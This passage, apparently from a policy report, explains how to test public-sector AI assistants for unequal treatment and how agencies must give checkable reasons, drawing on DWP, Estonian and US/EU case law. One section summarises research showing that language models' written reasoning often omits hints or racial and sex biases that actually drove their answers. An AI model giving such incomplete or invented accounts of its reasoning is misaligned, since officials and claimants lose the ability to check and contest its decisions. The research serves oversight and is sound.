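Scorers should not see the users' messages or know which version produced which answer. They check the substance against the lawyer's list and rate tone, length and reading level on a separate sheet. Without that separation, a warm answer that leaves out the deadline may score better than a curt one that includes it. An answer is worse in substance if someone who followed it would claim less money, claim later or have to do more to get it.

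A refusal counts as a failure if the guidance contains the answer. If the assistant asks a clarifying question, the tester sends a scripted reply with the same facts for both versions and scores the final answer. The extra question still counts as a small burden if only one group has to answer it. Automated graders can score thousands of answers cheaply, but their scores can also change with wording, so people should check a random sample from each version, including answers the graders passed.

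### A paired test in numbers

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 cases in two versions, one written in the style of group A and one in the style of group B, and, for simplicity, runs each version once.

| | B's answer right | B's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A's answer right** | 872 | 38 |
| **A's answer wrong** | 17 | 73 |

Group A's answers are right in 910 cases and group B's in 889, so overall accuracy is again about 90%. In 945 pairs the two versions fared equally well or equally badly, and these pairs contain no evidence about unequal treatment. The other 55 split 38 to 17 against group B. If the style made no difference, each of the 55 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the split would usually be close to even. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

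(38 − 17)² / (38 + 17) = 21² / 55 ≈ 8.0.

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 200 attempts (p ≈ 0.005). The net gap is 21 cases in 1,000, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from about 0.7 to 3.5 points. If real questions resembled the test cases, group B would get 2,100 more wrong answers than group A for every 100,000 questions each group asked.

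Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both groups face equally difficult questions. An analyst who treated the same results as two unrelated samples of 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.12 and might report finding no difference between the groups.

Some of the 55 differences are probably random variation between runs. The agency can estimate how many by sending group A's version twice and counting how often the two results differ. Random variation should go against each group about equally often, so it adds to both the 38 and the 17 but does not easily explain the gap between them.

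Repeated runs of a case do not count as extra cases, because five runs of 200 cases contain much less information than one run of 1,000 different cases. The tester should calculate the share of right answers for each version of a case, take the difference, and average the differences across cases. To test that average, a computer can swap the A and B labels at random within each case, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

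### Many comparisons, and tests that find nothing

An agency will want to compare many groups, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and a threshold of p < 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the assistant treats everyone equally. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold would then be 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.005 for group B would not be significant.

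Dismissing the gap on that basis would be a mistake, because a missed disparity costs claimants money, while a false alarm only means another round of testing. The agency can name a few main comparisons in advance, apply the correction to those, and treat any other suspicious result as a lead to test again on new cases. If it makes hundreds of comparisons, a method such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may work better, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

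The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equality, because an agency could then pass by keeping its tests small. If the agency had tested only 100 pairs and found four against group B and two against group A, the gap would be two points, almost the same as before. McNemar's statistic would be only 0.67, far from significant. But the confidence interval would run from about 3 points in group B's favour to 7 points against it, so the test could not rule out a serious problem.

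To claim equality, the agency has to choose the largest gap it would accept and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the two versions differ in about 5% of pairs, the agency needs around 1,900 pairs to get an interval of one percentage point either side of the measured gap. The measured gap will rarely be exactly zero, even if the assistant treats both groups equally, so the agency would need over 5,000 pairs for a four-in-five chance of passing with a one-point limit. Halving the acceptable gap would quadruple these numbers.

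### A threshold the agency can defend

The agency should write down its threshold, with reasons, before it runs the test, because staff who already know that the gap is 2.1 points will find it easy to decide that 2.5 is tolerable. No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the agency needs a threshold to determine when it must investigate, delay the launch or switch a feature off. A gap below the threshold may still be unlawful.

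The Department for Work and Pensions uses the four-fifths rule, which originated in American guidance on hiring. In its assessment of a fraud detection model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts divide one group's rate by another's and call the disparity "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25. They use the rule alongside a test of statistical significance, which can pick up trivial differences.

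The rule works poorly for an assistant's answers. In the worked example, group B's accuracy divided by group A's is 0.98, which passes easily. The ratio of their error rates is 1.23, which also passes, even though group B gets 2,100 more wrong answers. If one group got accurate answers 94% of the time and another 76%, the accuracy ratio would be 0.81 and would still pass, although the second group would get flawed answers four times as often.

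An agency could more easily defend a threshold based on harm. If the assistant repeatedly reaches a wrong conclusion about entitlement in only one version of a case, the agency should fix the fault before launch, whatever the average gap. It could limit the average gap to one point for errors that lose people money and set a looser limit for a missing link. No statute sets these limits, so the agency would have to show how it weighed the number of users, the likely loss and the cost of improvement. It should also test its telephone staff or web pages on the same cases. If they serve group B even worse, delaying the assistant might do more harm than launching it, but the agency would still have to reduce any gap it could reasonably avoid.

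### Groups the agency cannot identify

Many agencies do not know their users' ethnicity, religion or disabilities. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant people have given a usable answer. Too few of the claimants whose requests the fraud model had flagged had done so, so DWP measured only one protected characteristic, age, which it calculates from dates of birth. It therefore could not examine groups that share several characteristics, such as older disabled women.

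The 70% rule has a sensible purpose, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer them. If claimants who distrust the department skip them most often, the remaining data could make the model look fairer than it is. But the rule leaves sex, race and disability untested while the response rate stays low. DWP could instead choose a smaller random sample and follow up by phone and post until enough people replied.

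A paired test avoids part of this problem, since the tester writes the messages and needs no data about real users. But the messages may caricature how people write, particularly if one person or one model writes all the "dialect" versions. A better method is to recruit people from different groups, give them the same invented facts in their first language, and ask them to write the question in their own words. Some will leave out a fact that matters, and the test will then also measure whether the assistant asks for it.

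An agency can also check its live service using features it can already observe, such as language, message length and spelling mistakes. If answers get worse as spelling gets worse, the agency has found an arbitrary difference in treatment without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

### What DWP measured in its fraud model

According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which support people until their first regular payment. A member of staff then approves or declines each flagged request.

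DWP at first withheld the details of its fairness results on the ground that they could help fraudsters, while stating in its annual report that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination (*DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project). The charity later obtained an internal analysis from February 2024 under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. A significant disparity can have a lawful explanation, but nobody outside the department could judge that without the figures. After criticism from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its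 analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

DWP's assessment, published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. If someone made several requests, DWP picked one at random so that no person counted twice. It then calculated two ratios for each group. One compares how often the model flagged the group's requests, and the other compares how often staff declined those flagged requests. DWP treats a declined request as proof that the flag was correct.

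| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
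| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 is stronger evidence of a fault. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags for this group were much less likely to be correct. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups. It decided to retrain the model but keep using it, and described concerns about discrimination as minimal.

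DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above one or both are below it. This can hide unfairness, as the result for couples shows. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants and staff decline half of those, so the other 50 are checked needlessly. On DWP's ratios, the model would flag 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples and staff would decline about ten, so about 73 would be checked needlessly. Couples would therefore face more needless checks than single people, although DWP classed their result as good. If the model's flags were correct much less than half the time for single claimants, the difference could disappear or reverse. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because DWP published only the ratios.

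The second ratio also depends on staff judgment. If staff are quicker to disbelieve some groups, their refusals will make the model's flags look accurate. DWP reduces this risk by mixing in requests that the model did not flag and not telling staff which are which. This is good practice when testing any assistant that officials use.

Section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so the ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is evidence about a protected group, although DWP also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar"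 was not a risk factor in the model. This leaves the ratio unexplained, because other facts in a claim can correlate with nationality.

Whether the disparities can be justified depends partly on what the model achieves. Flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by a median of one day. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's most senior official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP argues that its wider controls prevented much more fraud, but those savings do not depend on whom this model flags.

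### The live test on Universal Credit reviews

DWP is now trying a model on a larger task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reported that the department was testing one to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff would make all the decisions. In these reviews, staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. They may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

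DWP has good reason to choose claims for review more accurately. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that only 20% of the claims DWP reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, a smaller share than it had expected. A better model could spare many people with correct claims a needless review, but it could also concentrate the remaining needless reviews on one group.

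DWP does not appear to have published any fairness results for the live test. An MP had asked it how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. In its answer, given four weeks before the news report and published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This may be literally correct, because a case review is not necessarily a fraud investigation and staff decide on flagged advances, but it does not show which groups the models single out for checks. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal documents obtained by a campaign group had already shown disparities in several of the department's pilot models.

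The most useful measure for the live test would be the share of each group's correct claims that staff review. To estimate it, DWP needs to review some claims at random, whatever score the model gives them, because otherwise it will know little about the claims the model does not select. It should also record how long reviews last, how often payments stop during them, and which groups turn out to be underpaid. A group that the model rarely selects avoids reviews but may also miss out on money it is owed.

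### An audit by interview in Estonia

Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office used a different method for its *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024), which covers automated decision-making (ADM). The auditors chose three systems already in use that affected many people and carried a real risk of discrimination: Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites; OTT, which predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within a year; and the system that controls automatic border gates. They reviewed documents, consulted experts and put 15 questions to the bodies responsible, including how each body defined fairness, which tools it used to detect bias, and how people could dispute a result.

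This kind of audit is cheap and can quickly reveal that nobody is responsible for a problem. The auditors found no tools for detecting bias and no equality impact assessments for Bürokratt or OTT. Each body that ran a Bürokratt chatbot dealt with bias in its own way, without a common definition of fairness. The interior ministry could not answer the auditors' questions about the border gates, so they assumed that the ministry had no such safeguards either. Jobseekers were not told that OTT had contributed to a decision about them.

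The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia acknowledges that it consulted only three experts and did not test what the systems produced, so its findings on outcomes rest largely on what the systems' owners believed. OTT's owner knew of no discrimination and reasoned that a person always made the final decision. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because OTT's data include gender and health restrictions and nobody had compared its errors between groups.

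The interviews still helped identify what to test. Bürokratt's chatbots sometimes misunderstood dialect and slang, but the audit recorded that this did not make their output biased. Asking each of a few hundred questions in both standard Estonian and dialect could have shown whether that was true.

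## Giving reasons that can be checked and challenged

An agency can use a paired test to find out whether its assistant treats two groups differently, but a claimant cannot run one. She usually has only the letter about her own case, so she depends on the reasons in it to spot a mistake or to find out that a neighbour in the same position did better.

### What a notice has to contain

In the late 1960s, officials in New York City could stop someone's welfare payments without warning. After residents sued, the city began requiring caseworkers who doubted that someone was still eligible to discuss their doubts with that person first. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent a letter giving its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. The recipient could send this official a written statement but could not appear in person, and a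 full hearing came only after the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus, one of the 20 people who sued, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs.

The majority in the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) ruled for the residents. It held that welfare is a legal entitlement, so the constitutional guarantee of due process, or fair procedure, requires the city to hold a hearing before it stops the payments. The city must first give the recipient "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons". The decision-maker must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. They must also state their reasons and indicate the evidence they relied on, but need not write a full opinion.

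The Court found no fault with the city's letters, since each recipient had also met a caseworker who explained the city's exact doubts. But most recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, so the Court objected that they could not speak to the official who decided it. The Court wrote that the opportunity to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". The leading American case on reasons therefore also supports adapting a procedure to the person.

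Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people who had never been entitled to the money and could not repay it. The Court later gave costs more weight in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it let the government stop disability payments before a hearing and told courts to balance the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. American judges have since applied this balancing test to formulas.

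An adequate notice gives the rule, the facts the agency found, how it applied the rule to those facts, and how to contest the result. Suppose a letter to the parent with the sick child reads only, "You missed a compulsory appointment without good reason." It contains a rule and a conclusion but no facts. The parent cannot tell whether the official did not believe the child was ill or thought a neighbour could have helped, and so does not know what evidence to send.

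European law imposes similar obligations. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand how the official resolved the main disputed points. Parona argues that an EU body would breach its duty to give reasons if it refused the restaurant owner in Zußner and Wang her bonus without identifying the requirement she had failed to meet.

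### A lower budget and no reason for it

On 1 July 2011 Idaho's health department notified adults with developmental disabilities of cuts to their budgets. They were eligible for care in institutions but lived at home or in the community, with help from Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. An assessor visited each person every year, recorded their needs on a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a program. The program began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes.

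Each notice came with copies of the form and the calculation, so people could see how their total was calculated but not why it had fallen since the previous year. The department argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court disagreed and found one version of the notice inadequate because it did not explain the reductions.

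In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Chief Judge Lynn Winmill examined the formula itself. Officials had built it from a set of 3,512 records, but only 733 were usable because the rest had errors or gaps. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The department estimated that the formula would give up to 15% of participants too little, but had never checked how many it actually affected. Staff used to reconsider budgets on request and had raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the department had abolished that review. The department argued that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget, and Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics".

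Participants could appeal, but they had to show a risk to their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Officials who rejected an appeal at the first stage gave no reasons. Participants could look at their scores in the assessor's booklet but could not copy them or use them at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

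Winmill held that both the unreliable formula and the weak appeal process violated due process. The department had 90 days to file four plans. It had to let participants use the relevant pages of the booklet at hearings, secure a suitable representative for each person before confirming a cut, define "health and safety", and improve the formula and test it regularly.

Winmill also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice, largely because of one box that an assessor could tick to show she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. Suppose she recorded that a man had become better at dressing himself. The notice gave him enough to respond to if she had watched him dress, but if she had relied on somebody else's comments, he would not know whose they were or how to answer them. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a compulsory explanation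 beside the second.

An assistant that drafts the sentence "Records indicate that your mobility has improved" makes the same mistake as that box. The letter has to identify the record, its date and what it contains about the person's mobility.

The victory has helped participants less than the ruling promised. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group involved in the case, the court approved a settlement in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair system when the judge appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

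### A change of rule that nobody announced

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, needs help with every daily activity. Arkansas paid for 56 hours of care a week until February 2016, when it cut his hours to 32. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgment to set the hours. Under the new system, software used a person's answers to 286 questions to place them in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

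A month before the change, an official had written to participants that their scheme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The formal notice inviting public comment gave the new name and a higher rate of pay for carers but did not mention the tiers, which appeared only in a 242-page packet.

Ledgerwood and six others sued. Louella Jones, whose hours had fallen from 40 to 19, testified that she had gone without food and had sat in soiled clothing. In November 2017, the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order that protected the seven from cuts under the new system (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). The judges thought the department had probably broken the state law on public notice of new rules. In May 2018, the trial court barred the department from using the tiers to set anyone's hours until it had adopted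 the rule properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

This ruling was about announcing the rule, while a separate federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), was about explaining it to each person. Another participant, Ethel Jacobs, won her claims about notice and a permanent injunction, but lost her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards. An agency can therefore have a definite formula and still fail to explain its result to the person affected.

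By the claimants' own figures, the new system raised hours of care for 43% of participants and cut them for 47%, so the department could argue that it was allocating care more objectively. But nobody could make or dispute that argument in public before the change, because the notice did not mention it. An agency could repeat the mistake by editing a language model assistant's standing instructions so that it recommends less care for the same facts. Such an edit may change a rule, so the agency should check whether the law requires an announcement.

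### Results that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with those of pupils across Texas. The company SAS calculated the scores and kept its software secret, even from the district. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The district's goal was to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

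The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how hard it was to find or correct an error in a teacher's score. The school district did not check the scores it received from SAS. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again and every other teacher's score might change.

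Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers in a 1982 case who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed, and the appeals court ruled that this denied them due process. Smith concluded that the teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and let their claim about unfair procedure go forward. He rejected their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and a breach of equal protection, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

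The district had argued that it could not disclose a company's trade secrets. Smith answered that an agency in this position should drop the policy and keep the secrets confidential. The parties settled. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

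If a benefits agency uses a language model on a case and does not keep the text it gave the model, or the supplier withdraws that version of the model, nobody can repeat the run to check it. Even with the same text and version, the model might give a different answer, so the agency should also keep the original output.

The Dutch government was even more secretive about SyRI, the subject of a ruling by the Hague District Court (2020). SyRI compared government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and could draw on 17 categories of data. When someone's records matched secret indicators, the system could produce a risk report, which officials could use for up to 20 months and keep for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report.

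The government told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, and that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The judges could not assess the first claim because the government had not disclosed the model to them either. They accepted that fraud was costly and that the state had a pressing need to fight it. But they held that the law had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion into private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Hague District Court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

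The American claimants had to show they had property at stake, such as a benefit or a job. The Dutch claimants, mostly civil society groups, did not have to show that anyone had lost money, because their case concerned privacy. A similar privacy argument might apply to an assistant used by officials that labels people as risks long before anyone refuses them anything.

The Dutch government's worry was reasonable, because publishing an exact threshold can help people cheat. But that risk is not a reason to stop a judge from seeing the indicators in confidence.

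### Rights to an explanation

Maximilien Lanna, who wrote the French answer in Zußner and Wang, explains that French agencies must state in a decision if they used an algorithm. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without that statement has been void. On request, the agency must tell the person how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and how much weight each factor had in that person's case. Lanna concludes that if an agency cannot explain a machine learning system, it may use it only to support a human decision.

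In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that the credit company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

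The court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the secret against the person's right. This avoids the choice Smith gave Houston between keeping a formula secret and being able to dismiss teachers. The ruling's main limit is that it covers only automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22. If an official has genuinely considered the case, a claimant may need to rely on the national duty to give reasons instead. The ruling also does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

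Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the decision. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and they consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to see the code, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

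Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now unclear. The EU's postponement to 2 December 2027 covers the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may formally be in force already. However, it depends on the postponed classification, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

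A right to an individual explanation does little to reveal a fault that affects everyone. The Spanish Supreme Court dealt with this problem on 11 September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for transparency, had found that BOSCO was refusing some people who qualified, and asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed.

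The Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to provide the code. It accepted that both interests could justify secrecy in some cases, but found they did not outweigh the public's interest in checking a program that determines access to a social right. The state's copyright also carried less weight than a private company's would, because the government does not sell BOSCO to competitors.

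The Luxembourg court held that a formula is not an explanation, and the Madrid court ordered the release of a program. The rulings are compatible because the courts were protecting different readers. A customer needs to know what happened in her own case, while a group such as Civio needs to find errors that affect everyone's cases.

Access to code, as in the BOSCO ruling, would help someone inspect a rules engine but would reveal less about a language model. A model's code is mostly general-purpose, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that few people could interpret. An agency could do more to help outsiders check the assistant by publishing its standing instructions, approved documents and test cases, and by letting researchers send it questions.

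### A model's account of its own reasoning

Text from a language model gives an agency's real reasons for a decision only if it includes whatever actually led to the result. Copying such text into the decision letter would be convenient, because a model can produce an explanation in seconds and many models write out their reasoning before they answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation discloses what influenced its answer by introducing a known influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.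 Claude's reasoning was usually longer when it left the hint out, so the detail in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) describes an experiment closer to an official's work, in which models chose which job applicants to interview. When the researchers added ordinary details, such as a description of the employer, selection rates differed by race and sex by up to 12%, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this difference.

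Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched automatically for features that influence models' decisions about jobs, loans and university places but don't appear in the models' justifications. Their software proposed features that might matter, then changed each one in the applications to see whether the decisions shifted. The features they found included an applicant's English proficiency and how formally the applicant wrote. A benefits agency has to worry about the same features, and a claimant would not find them in the model's explanation.

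Other results are more encouraging. In a separate 2025 study, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both and justifies each answer must have invented at least one of the justifications. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. Also in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to hide an influence on their answer when using that influence requires step-by-step reasoning.

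A claimant's spelling can easily affect a model's judgement without appearing in its written reasoning, because the model needs no written steps to rate a fluent account as more believable. The exact percentages from 2025 no longer describe current models, which are all newer. Suppliers also often provide only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more.

People invent justifications too. An official may sincerely cite a gap in the evidence when the claimant's tone was the real reason. The law deals with this by holding officials to the reasons they gave at the time. American courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when deciding, and English courts are wary of reasons that an agency supplies after someone has sued. An official can also answer questions under oath, while a model asked about last month's decision only generates new text about it.

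A model is easier to check than an official in one respect. An official who knows that a claimant writes badly cannot decide the case again without that knowledge, but an agency can run the model twice on the same facts and change only the quality of the writing. If the recommendation changes, the stated reasons were incomplete. The test also produces the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because it shows which changes in the data would have changed the result.

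A public body can use a model to draft reasons, but it should not treat the draft as evidence of why the model recommended a refusal. The official must decide whether the rule and the facts in the letter justify the result on their own, and must be willing to defend them. The problem is much smaller if a rules engine made the calculation, because the engine's record of the failed condition is the actual basis of the result and the model only has to put it into words.

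### When every letter is different

An assistant that adapts its explanations to each person can also make decisions hard to compare, even if every explanation is accurate. Suppose the agency refuses two people a benefit because their savings are too high. One letter gives the savings limit and the person's total. The other says, in a warmer tone, that the benefit is for households with few resources of their own. If the two people compared letters, they might not realise that the agency had applied the same rule to them, or that it had counted their savings differently.

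Advisers and courts also rely on comparing cases. A welfare adviser who sees the same odd sentence in ten letters will suspect a fault in the system. In Idaho, the claimants could bring one case on behalf of about 3,600 people because they were challenging procedures that the department applied to all of them. If an assistant had written a different explanation for each person, the department could have argued more easily that each letter raised different questions.

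An agency should adapt only the presentation of a notice to the reader's needs, as with the assistant's answers. An Idaho service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read the budget notice. If an agency sends only its standard letter, people with dementia, limited English or poor sight may have no real notice.

### A refusal with a fixed core

Suppose a single woman of 52 claims Universal Credit. She has £6,000 in a current account and £11,000 in an ISA. The official refuses the claim because her savings exceed £16,000. The fixed core of the letter could read as follows.

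> We have refused your claim for Universal Credit of 2 November 2026 because you have more than £16,000 in savings, the limit set by regulation 18 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013. The bank statements you sent us on 4 November show £6,000 in your current account and £11,000 in your ISA. The total is £17,000, which is £1,000 over the limit. We leave out some money, such as most benefit arrears paid to you in the last 12 months, but we did not leave out any of yours. Software added up your savings, and an official checked the total and made the decision. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at the decision again by 16 December 2026, for free, online, by phone or by post. If we do not change it, you can appeal to an independent tribunal. The reason code for this decision is Savings 1, version 3.

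Software fills in the figures and dates from the case record, so the model cannot alter them. Everyone the agency refuses for this reason gets the same headings in the same order. An adviser can use the code to match letters about the same rule, and the version number to see whether the agency has changed the standard text. The agency can publish that text, along with the number of people who received it and how many of them later won.

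The model can write a short introduction and explain the core in other words. For someone who asked for simple language, it might write: "You have £17,000 in savings. The limit is £16,000, so we cannot pay you Universal Credit. If any of your savings came from late benefit payments, tell us. Some of that money may not count. You have until 16 December to ask us to look again." For someone who asked for more detail, it might explain how the agency treats joint accounts or money held for somebody else. The agency can also send the letter in Welsh, in large print or as a recording, and have someone read it out by phone, but every version should include the core.

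A friendlier draft could do harm. "You've built up some good savings, so Universal Credit isn't right for you at the moment. Do come back if things change!" is polite and easy to read, but it leaves out the savings limit, the woman's total and the deadline for challenging the decision. It might also lead her to spend her savings and claim again. If people spend money in order to qualify, the department can treat them as though they still had it, so her second claim could fail too.

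Before sending a letter, the agency can give the adapted text, without the core, to someone who has not seen the case and ask them to identify the rule, the amounts, the deadline and the route to challenge. If they cannot identify all of these, the adapted text has lost information. A second model could do this for every letter, with staff checking a sample. Software should separately compare each figure and date in the adapted text with the case record.

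The line about uncounted money matters most in this case. Four months earlier, the woman received £2,500 in arrears of Personal Independence Payment, and the money is still in her current account. The rules exclude it for 12 months, so only £14,500 of her savings counts, which is below the limit. Neither the official nor the software took this into account. Because she has the core, she can point out the arrears and ask for a new decision.

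She may also find the mistake by comparing letters with a neighbour. If the neighbour's letter lists £2,500 of arrears under "Money we did not count" and hers lists none, they can see that the department has applied the same rule differently, and she can ask it why.

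## Assistants that advise officials

The official who refused the woman's Universal Credit claim had checked the software's total and still missed her £2,500 in arrears. Governments often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will make the decision, and British law relaxes its safeguards on automated decisions when a person is meaningfully involved. How much this protects a claimant depends on what the official can see, how much time they have, and what happens when they disagree with the software. A dispute over American humanities grants shows failures in all three, and the lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony of a kind outsiders rarely get to read.

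### How ChatGPT came to label humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that has paid for research, books, archives and museum programmes since 1965. Outside experts and staff review each application, a council makes a recommendation, and the agency's head decides. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the case, reconstructs how officials chose which grants to cancel.

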